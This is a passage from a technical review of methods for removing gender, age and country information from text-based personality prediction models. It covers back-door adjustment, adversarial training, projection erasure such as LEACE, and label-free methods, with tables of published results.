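|---|---|---|
| Language only | .214 | .360 |
| Census variables only | .326 | .370 |
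| Both in one ordinary model | .352 | .394 |
| Residualized control | .376 | .440 |
| Factor adaptation | .353 | .452 |
| Residualized factor adaptation | .396 | .482 |

Adding the census variables to thousands of language features barely improved the predictions, for the same reason that a single gender feature has little effect in back-door adjustment. The more elaborate methods improved predictions for all five outcomes, but the results may not carry over to personality, because a county's average age and income are strongly related to its health, whereas a person's gender and age explain only a few percent of the variance in most traits.

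Factor adaptation also needs a lot of data. With 11 factors, 12,000 language features would produce another 132,000. Zamani and colleagues had at most 1,749 counties, so they compressed each set of features before fitting the final model. In PANDORA, only 599 users have both Big Five scores and a gender label, which is too few to estimate a separate weight for each gender and word without similar compression.

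Some evidence for using individual traits comes from language models that receive information about authors during pretraining. *Large Human Language Models* (2023) reports that pretraining with both group attributes and individual traits helped assess personality. Using only information about the individual worked better for identifying the stance of a single document.

When a demographic label is missing, a model can use a predicted one. Gjurković and colleagues gave some of their PANDORA models predicted gender, along with measures of writing style, word categories and the Reddit communities where people posted. Adding all of these features to word and character counts reduced accuracy for every trait except conscientiousness. For agreeableness, the correlation fell from .232 to .181. They did not test predicted gender separately. Their gender classifier also used the text, so its predictions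 could add only what it had learned from its larger training sample.

Demographic inputs can increase accuracy while widening the gap between groups' average predictions. In the earlier neuroticism example, the text-based score correlated with self-reports at .31. Adding the author's actual gender would barely change the correlation, raising the variance explained from 9.6% to 9.8%. But women's and men's average predictions would differ by the full 0.40 standard deviations, while the part of the prediction that comes from text would have a standard deviation of only about 0.25. The gap would therefore grow from about 1.15 to 1.6 times the spread within each gender. A randomly chosen woman would have a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen man 87% of the time, up from 79%.

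Residualized control keeps the average gap between demographic groups by design, because it adds the demographic prediction back at the end. To remove the gap, a researcher would have to leave out that prediction, and even then phrases like "love you" could preserve some of it. Factor adaptation can correct for a word that is misleading for one group, but it doesn't require the groups to have equal scores.

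### Removing real differences

One objection to adjustment is that women and men differ in some traits, so removing the difference makes scores less accurate, a problem called over-adjustment. In the neuroticism example, removing all gender information from the predicted score reduces its correlation with self-reports from .31 to about .24.

That loss doesn't affect comparisons among women, because subtracting the same number from every woman's score leaves their order unchanged. In comparisons between women and men, however, the adjusted score removes whatever part of the gap is real. The separate regressions described above are better for this purpose because they keep the gap that people report, including any part of it that comes from how women and men answer questionnaires.

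The objection is stronger for characteristics that personality can influence. Personality doesn't change a person's age, but conscientiousness may lead people to stay in education longer. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect of conscientiousness. The same applies to income, occupation and marital status. A researcher should therefore have a reason for each control, instead of controlling for every label in the dataset.

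### Different results for the same score

Standardizing within groups can give two people different scores for the same prediction, just as separate questionnaire norms can give them different scores for the same answers. With a gap of 1.15 within-gender standard deviations between the average predictions for women and men, a woman and a man whose predicted neuroticism is midway between those averages are placed at the 28th percentile among women and the 72nd among men.

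But equal predicted scores don't mean equal traits if the model relies heavily on gender. When a woman and a man have the same average self-report score, her predicted score is higher than his by about 1.0 times the spread within each gender before standardization, and lower by only 0.1 afterwards. By this measure, separate norms come much closer to equal treatment.

The law may rule out adjusting scores by demographic group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Back-door adjustment and reweighted training don't change anyone's score according to their own demographic label, so the same text doesn't get two different scores. But they don't guarantee equal average scores across groups.

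### Unstable estimates for small groups

Every adjustment requires an estimate for each group, and estimates from small groups are imprecise. The average score of 20 people has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations, which is larger than many of the group differences the adjustment is meant to correct. Dividing PANDORA's users by gender, age band and region would produce groups of about 20 people or fewer.

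Back-door adjustment with several confounders requires the share of people in every combination of confounder values. Landeiro and Culotta suggest counting the combinations directly if the dataset is large. Otherwise, a researcher can model the confounders in pairs, or assume that they are independent and multiply their separate shares. This assumption is risky for social media data because the women on a platform may, for example, be older on average than the men.

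For group averages, a common solution is to move unreliable estimates towards the overall average:

adjusted group average = overall average + n / (n + k) × (group average − overall average)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance of the true group averages. If scores within groups have a standard deviation of 1 and true group averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, then k = 25. A group of 232 people keeps 90% of its estimated difference, while a group of 20 keeps only 44%. If a model's scores for the smaller group are 0.4 standard deviations too high, the correction removes about 0.18 on average and leaves 0.22. This makes the estimates more stable, but people in the smallest groups get the least correction.

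## Removing demographic information from text representations

Many current trait models start from a representation, the vector of numbers that encodes a text. Information about gender is spread across the vector, so researchers can't delete it the way they could delete "husband" from a word list. They can instead train the network to produce vectors from which gender or age is hard to recover, or edit the vectors afterwards.

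### Adversarial training

Adversarial training connects three parts. An encoder turns each text into a vector, a predictor estimates the trait from that vector, and an adversary tries to guess the author's gender from the same vector. For each batch of texts:

1. The encoder produces the vectors, and the other two parts make their guesses.
2. The adversary adjusts its weights to guess gender better.
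3. The predictor adjusts its weights to predict the trait better.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to help the predictor and hinder the adversary.

The adversary minimizes the gender loss, while the encoder and predictor minimize

trait loss − λ × gender loss

The trait loss can be the average squared error. The gender loss is the average negative log of the probability the adversary assigned to the correct gender. With equal numbers of women and men, an adversary that always assigns each gender a probability of 50% has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and a better one has a lower loss. λ sets how much trait accuracy the encoder loses to hide gender.

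Suppose λ is 1 and trait scores have a variance of 1. One encoder has a trait loss of 0.80 and a gender loss of 0.30, and subtracting the second from the first gives a total loss of 0.50. Another has losses of 0.84 and 0.69, for a total of 0.15. Training favours the second encoder because its total is lower. This adversary can then predict gender no better than chance, but the correlation between predicted and self-report trait scores falls from about .45 to .40.

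*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a version of the method for both regression and classification. To hide age, the adversary would predict a number instead of a category.

Orgad and Belinkov tried adversarial training as a comparison in *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias without demographic labels, and found it too unstable to be practical.

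### Recovering the attribute afterwards

An adversary can fail to predict gender because the vectors no longer contain it, or because the encoder has learned to represent it in a form that adversary cannot detect. To find out which, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called an attacker, to predict gender from its vectors.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. Instead of personality, their models predicted either a tweet's sentiment (positive or negative, labeled using emojis) or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The encoder was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

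| Task | Attribute | Attacker accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age (under 35 or older) | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% in every case, which suggested that the attribute was gone. The attackers had the same design as the adversary but still did better than chance. For gender, adversarial training removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 percentage points by which the attacker had beaten chance.

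Stronger adversaries helped in some cases. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy in predicting race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the task at all. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the leakage.

These percentages are for single tweets, but a trait model usually has many posts per person, so a small leak per post can add up to a large one. If an attacker is right about 58.5% of tweets and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would identify the author's gender about 96% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because some people consistently write in ways that mislead the classifier, so the true figure would be lower.

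In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) questioned how general the leakage was. They repeated the gender and age experiments with the original code, then applied the trained attackers to other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts.

| Attacker accuracy after adversarial training | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets from the same collection | 53.7% | 53.5% |
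| Blogs | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Other social media posts | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 52.6% | Not tested |
| Another Twitter dataset | 50.7% | Not tested |

The attackers' accuracy on new data was close to chance, except for age in blogs. This was also the case without adversarial training. An attacker that identified age correctly for 67.9% of tweets from the original collection was right only 50% to 51% of the time on other data. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new text.

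But these experiments don't show that the vectors contained no gender information. The researchers reused the old attackers instead of training new ones on the new texts, where gender might show in other ways. They also did not re-examine race, which had leaked the most. Elazar and Goldberg had already tested for race on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%, higher than before. The race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, however, so race was unusually easy to detect.

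Auditors of a trait model should therefore train a new attacker and test it on people who are not in the training data, preferably on more than one platform.

### Erasure by projection

Projection methods edit finished vectors. They use gender labels to find the directions in which women's and men's vectors differ, then subtract each vector's component along those directions. For a direction w of length 1, the edited vector is

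new vector = x − (w · x) w

where w · x measures how far the vector x extends along w. Once a researcher has found the directions, they can edit a new person's vector without knowing that person's gender.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) finds the directions one at a time. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict gender, remove the direction it relies on, and train another classifier on what is left. They repeat this because gender information can be spread across several directions. For example, if women write more about both weddings and yoga, removing the direction for weddings leaves the one for yoga.

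Removing a single well-chosen direction can be enough to hide gender from linear classifiers. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the direction between the average vectors for the two genders. This worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove why this works. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, women and men have the same average vector. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), achieves this with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors:

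new vector = x − W⁺ P W (x − average x)

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the part that covaries with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes one direction from the features.

| Method | Computed from the labels | Subtracted | Protection against linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Weights of a series of gender classifiers | One direction per round | Improves with each round |
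| Mean projection | Difference between the groups' average vectors | That direction | Complete |
| Spectral removal (SAL) | Covariance of each feature with gender | The directions that covary most | Complete, if it removes enough directions |
| LEACE | The same covariance, adjusted for correlations between features | One direction for two groups | Complete, with the smallest change |

The removal of demographic information is complete only on the data used to compute the directions. LEACE guarantees that least-squares regression can't predict a continuous attribute such as age.

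Adjusting for correlations between features can matter a lot. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. Llama 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with SAL, which damaged more of the information the model needed for other purposes.

If a trait model is linear, like the ridge regressions described earlier, LEACE also makes the model's average predictions equal for women and men in the data used for erasure. As shown earlier, equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates.

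### A two-feature example

Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first reflects vocabulary about worries and family, and correlates with gender at .50 and with self-reported neuroticism at .24. The second reflects irritable language, and correlates with neuroticism at .32 but not with gender. The best linear prediction of neuroticism has a correlation of

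√(.24² + .32²) = .40

The gender direction is the first feature. The trait direction has weights of .24 and .32 on the two features, or .6 and .8 after scaling to a length of 1. The cosine between the two directions, which measures how closely they align, is therefore .6.

Projection removes the first feature, and the correlation falls to .32, which is 80% of the original. In general, with features scaled like these, the share that survives is

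√(1 − cosine²) = √(1 − .36) = .80

The variance explained falls further, from 16% to about 10%.

Projection removes the whole first feature, including differences among women and among men that may reflect neuroticism. Subtracting group means keeps those differences:

new vector = x − average vector of the person's gender

Removing demographic information from a text representation is a form of residualization. Suppose gender correlates with neuroticism at .196, as in the earlier examples, and the researcher refits the trait model after each edit to the representation.

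| | Correlation with self-report, everyone | Correlation within each gender | Correlation of predictions with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | .40 | .36 | .30 |
| Projection | .32 | .33 | 0 |
| Subtracting group means | .36 | .37 | 0 |

Both methods remove the gender gap from the predictions, but subtracting each gender's mean loses no accuracy within either gender. Accuracy even rises slightly, because the refitted model no longer fits the gap between women and men. Unlike projection, however, this method requires the researcher to know the gender of everyone they want to score.

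Projection removes little of the correlation if the trait and gender directions are nearly at right angles. About 98% of the correlation remains when the cosine between them is .2, but only 44% when it is .9. A researcher can estimate the loss before erasing anything by calculating the cosine.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can still detect gender when women and men have the same average vector. Suppose women score either very high or very low on some feature, men all score near the middle, and the two averages are equal. No single cut-off separates the groups well, but a nonlinear classifier can learn that extreme scores indicate women.

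*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports such a case with GloVe, an older set of word vectors. After LEACE, a classifier could still tell female-associated from male-associated words with 96.3% accuracy. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced this to about 53%, but they also made the vectors worse at capturing similarity between words. The score on a test of this fell from .70 to .69 with LEACE and to .57 or .58 with FaRM and KRaM. These results concern the gender associations of words, not the gender of authors, but they show why a neural network trained on LEACE-edited vectors may still use gender.

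*Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes another nonlinear method, which repeatedly trains a neural classifier and moves each vector in the direction that makes the classifier least certain. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering demographic information without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

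Even linear erasure can leave bias in a model's decisions. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT vectors of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men the classifier correctly recognized, then combined the gaps across professions.

| | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
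| Original vectors | 79.3% | .198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | .084 |
| After LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | .158 |

Refitting brought back most of the gap. Researchers would normally fit a trait model after erasure, so the last row is probably more relevant.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a conflict is unavoidable when the outcome and the attribute are related. With a gender gap of 0.4 standard deviations in neuroticism, about 58% of women and 42% of men score above the overall average. If a model scores people in this upper half one point higher than those in the lower half, whatever their gender, women average 0.16 points more than men. To make the averages equal, erasure has to give women 0.16 points less than men in the same half. A linear method can avoid this only by removing all linear information about neuroticism.

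The problem grows with the strength of the association, so it should be fairly small for personality traits. Much stronger associations appear in the images that He and colleagues studied. In chest X-rays, a chest tube is closely associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had looked successful because an attempt to detect the tube from the vectors did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

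Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the group averages separately at each level of the outcome. It recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the X-rays. In a model of neuroticism, for example, women and men with the same level of neuroticism would have the same average vector, while the model could still reflect a real overall difference in neuroticism between the genders. TC-LEACE requires people with both trait scores and gender labels, and PANDORA has only 599 of them. Ordinary LEACE needs no trait scores, so it could use all 3,084 PANDORA users with gender labels.

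That number matters because the guarantee doesn't extend to new people. With few labelled users, chance differences distort the estimated gender direction, so subtracting it leaves part of the real direction behind. The table gives a rough calculation for vectors of 768 numbers, a common size. It assumes that the best linear classifier could initially identify gender from them with 90% accuracy, and that the features have normal distributions with equal spread and a known covariance.

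| Users with gender labels | Best linear accuracy on new people after erasure |
|---|---|
| 599 (232 women, 367 men) | 81% |
| 3,084 (1,331 women, 1,753 men) | 68% |
| 24,954 (half women, half men) | 57% |

The last row matches the number of Reddit users that Gjurković and colleagues collected for their gender classifier. Fitting the eraser on those users would remove much more of the gender information than fitting it only on the users with trait scores. Testing the eraser on the same users it was fitted on would be pointless, because a well-fitted linear classifier must score exactly at chance on them.

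### Erasure without demographic labels

Some platforms have no demographic labels at all, for instance for legal or privacy reasons. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tried using people's descriptions of themselves instead. Their method, H-SAL, turns each person's "About Me" text into a vector and finds the directions in the main text that vary most with it. It starts from the matrix

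Ω = average of (text vector × profile vectorᵀ)

Each entry in the matrix is the average product of one text feature and one profile feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its strongest patterns, then ranks the directions in the text vectors by how closely they vary with the profiles. In the main experiments, H-SAL removes the 50 highest-ranked directions from the text vectors.

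Shao and colleagues used data from four communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They predicted whether an answer had received enough votes to count as helpful, which has little to do with personality. Half the answers counted as helpful. They used vectors from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and kept each user's answers within a single part of the data so that no author appeared in both training and testing.

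The fairness measure, the TPR gap, is the difference between groups in how often the model correctly recognizes helpful and unhelpful answers, so lower is better. The table compares H-SAL with SAL, which uses the actual labels, and averages the results over the three language models.

| Attribute and community | Gap, no erasure | Gap, SAL | Gap, H-SAL | Task accuracy, no erasure and H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
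| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7%, 54.3% |
| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 54.7%, 53.3% |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8%, 58.1% |
| Gender, English | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 54.3%, 52.4% |
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4%, 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0%, 57.1% |
| Country, SuperUser | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 63.4%, 62.5% |
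| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3%, 57.8% |

H-SAL clearly reduced the country gap in three communities, and in two of them it did better than SAL, which uses labels. Removing 50 random directions barely changed the gaps, so the improvement didn't come from general damage to the vectors. A country label supports removing only a few directions, while profiles support removing more because they also mention employers, cities and languages. When H-SAL removed only five directions, the country gap in Mathematics was 8.4, larger than with SAL.

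Removing the extra directions lowered accuracy on the country data in Mathematics by 3.9 points, more than a third of the 11 points by which the original model beat guessing.

The gender results are much weaker. The SuperUser test set had only 376 answers, and the 95% interval for the gender gap ran from about 5 to 22 points before erasure and from 4 to 22 afterwards. Stack Overflow had almost no gender gap to remove. H-SAL also lowered accuracy in all four communities, where the models were not much better than guessing even before erasure. The method more reliably reduced gaps related to reputation and site activity, but these are not demographic attributes.

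H-SAL chooses what to remove without demographic labels, but Shao and colleagues needed them to build the test sets and measure the gaps. They inferred gender from first names, using a list of baby names from England and Wales, and country from the location users gave. Without labels, they would not have known that erasure worked for country on Stack Overflow but hardly at all on English. Researchers who use H-SAL elsewhere still need a labelled sample to check the result.

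H-SAL could also remove part of what a personality model should measure. People describe their personality in their profiles, for example by writing "I love meeting new people" or "introvert, cat person", so the directions that vary most with these profiles could carry extraversion as well as gender or country. The helpfulness results do not show how large this loss would be.

### Rewriting the text

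Researchers can also hide demographics by changing the words before a model turns them into vectors. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) describes two simple methods. Scrubbing deletes gendered words and names, which can leave ungrammatical sentences unlike those the language model learned from. Swapping adds a second copy of each training text in which, for example, "she" becomes "he", while the correct answer stays the same.

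For trait prediction, swapping "husband" and "wife" would teach the model to treat the two words as equivalent when predicting neuroticism. But it would leave other signs of the author's gender, such as topics and emoticons. It could also produce odd combinations of words, since replacing "husband" with "wife" in a woman's text would leave most of her other words unchanged.

In their main experiments, Tokpo and colleagues tested methods for removing gender stereotypes from language models, not information about authors' gender. They trained a classifier on the models' word vectors and found that much gender information remained even when standard bias scores had improved, so passing a standard bias test is poor evidence that the information is gone. None of the methods consistently reduced bias in downstream tasks when used alone.

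A fuller rewrite could also change style. Turning "ugh, so much homework!!!" into "I have a lot of homework" makes the author sound older, but the topic still suggests a student. It also removes the irritation, which may be evidence of neuroticism. Rewriting is used mainly to improve fairness, and a researcher would have to check how much trait information it removes.

### Tests on Big Five prediction

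No published test of LEACE, H-SAL or adversarial removal of gender or age seems to report both Big Five accuracy and how much demographic information remains in the representations. *GlobalTrait*, the 2018 study described earlier, used an adversary in Big Five prediction, but its purpose was to make word vectors from different languages indistinguishable. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of the individual subject when predicting personality from video, sound and text together.

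The closest text-only test is a related method by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations for Fair Personality Detection*. Their model, IPDN, tries to find the confounders without demographic labels. It works in four steps:

1. BERT turns a person's writing into a vector.
2. Two networks split the vector into "causal" and "biased" features. The training gives extra weight to easy examples when learning the biased features, on the assumption that models learn misleading shortcuts first.
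3. A clustering algorithm groups the biased features into typical patterns, 64 of them for the Big Five data.
4. The model combines each person's causal features with every pattern in turn and averages the predictions.

The last step resembles Landeiro and Culotta's back-door adjustment, with the learned patterns in place of gender. But nothing ensures that these patterns represent demographics. A word like "worried" may be an easy clue to neuroticism because it predicts the trait well, and the model could treat it as bias.

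The Big Five test used 2,468 stream-of-consciousness essays, not social media posts, and the models predicted only whether each writer was high or low on a trait. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the high and low groups. BERT is the fine-tuned model with no bias control. NWGM is an earlier adjustment method that uses a fixed list of words associated with age and gender.

| Trait | BERT | NWGM | IPDN |
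|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59.8 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 56.4 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Extraversion | 58.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Agreeableness | 54.7 | 60.2 | 60.9 |
| Neuroticism | 56.4 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Average | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |

On average, IPDN scored 3.5 points higher than BERT but only 0.6 points higher than the adjustment with a word list. The test set had about 494 essays, so each trait's score has a standard error of roughly 2 points. IPDN scored 58.8 without averaging over patterns, which suggests that this step helped.

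IPDN's higher accuracy does not show that its predictions became fairer. Zhu, Li and colleagues did not compare its errors between women and men or between age groups, and did not train a classifier to recover demographics from its features. IPDN could be more accurate because it ignores other misleading patterns, or because it is a larger and more flexible model.

Before applying IPDN, they did examine demographic bias in a simpler model trained on PANDORA to tell introverts from extraverts on the Myers-Briggs test. They used one version of the data in which one gender outnumbered the other five to one, and another in which the numbers were equal.

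| Gender ratio | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 68.1% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 47.6% | 38.5% |

Unequal numbers of younger and older users also increased both types of error. But both models were weak. The two error rates averaged 56% for the model trained on the 5-to-1 data, which is worse than guessing, and 43% for the model trained on balanced data, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from demographic confounding.

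IPDN also outperformed an earlier model when Zhu, Li and colleagues trained it on posts from a personality forum and tested it on PANDORA, with an average F1 score of 59.8 against 55.2. This fits the idea that IPDN relies less on patterns specific to one dataset, which Barrett and colleagues found that the gender attackers relied on. This test also used Myers-Briggs types, not Big Five scores.
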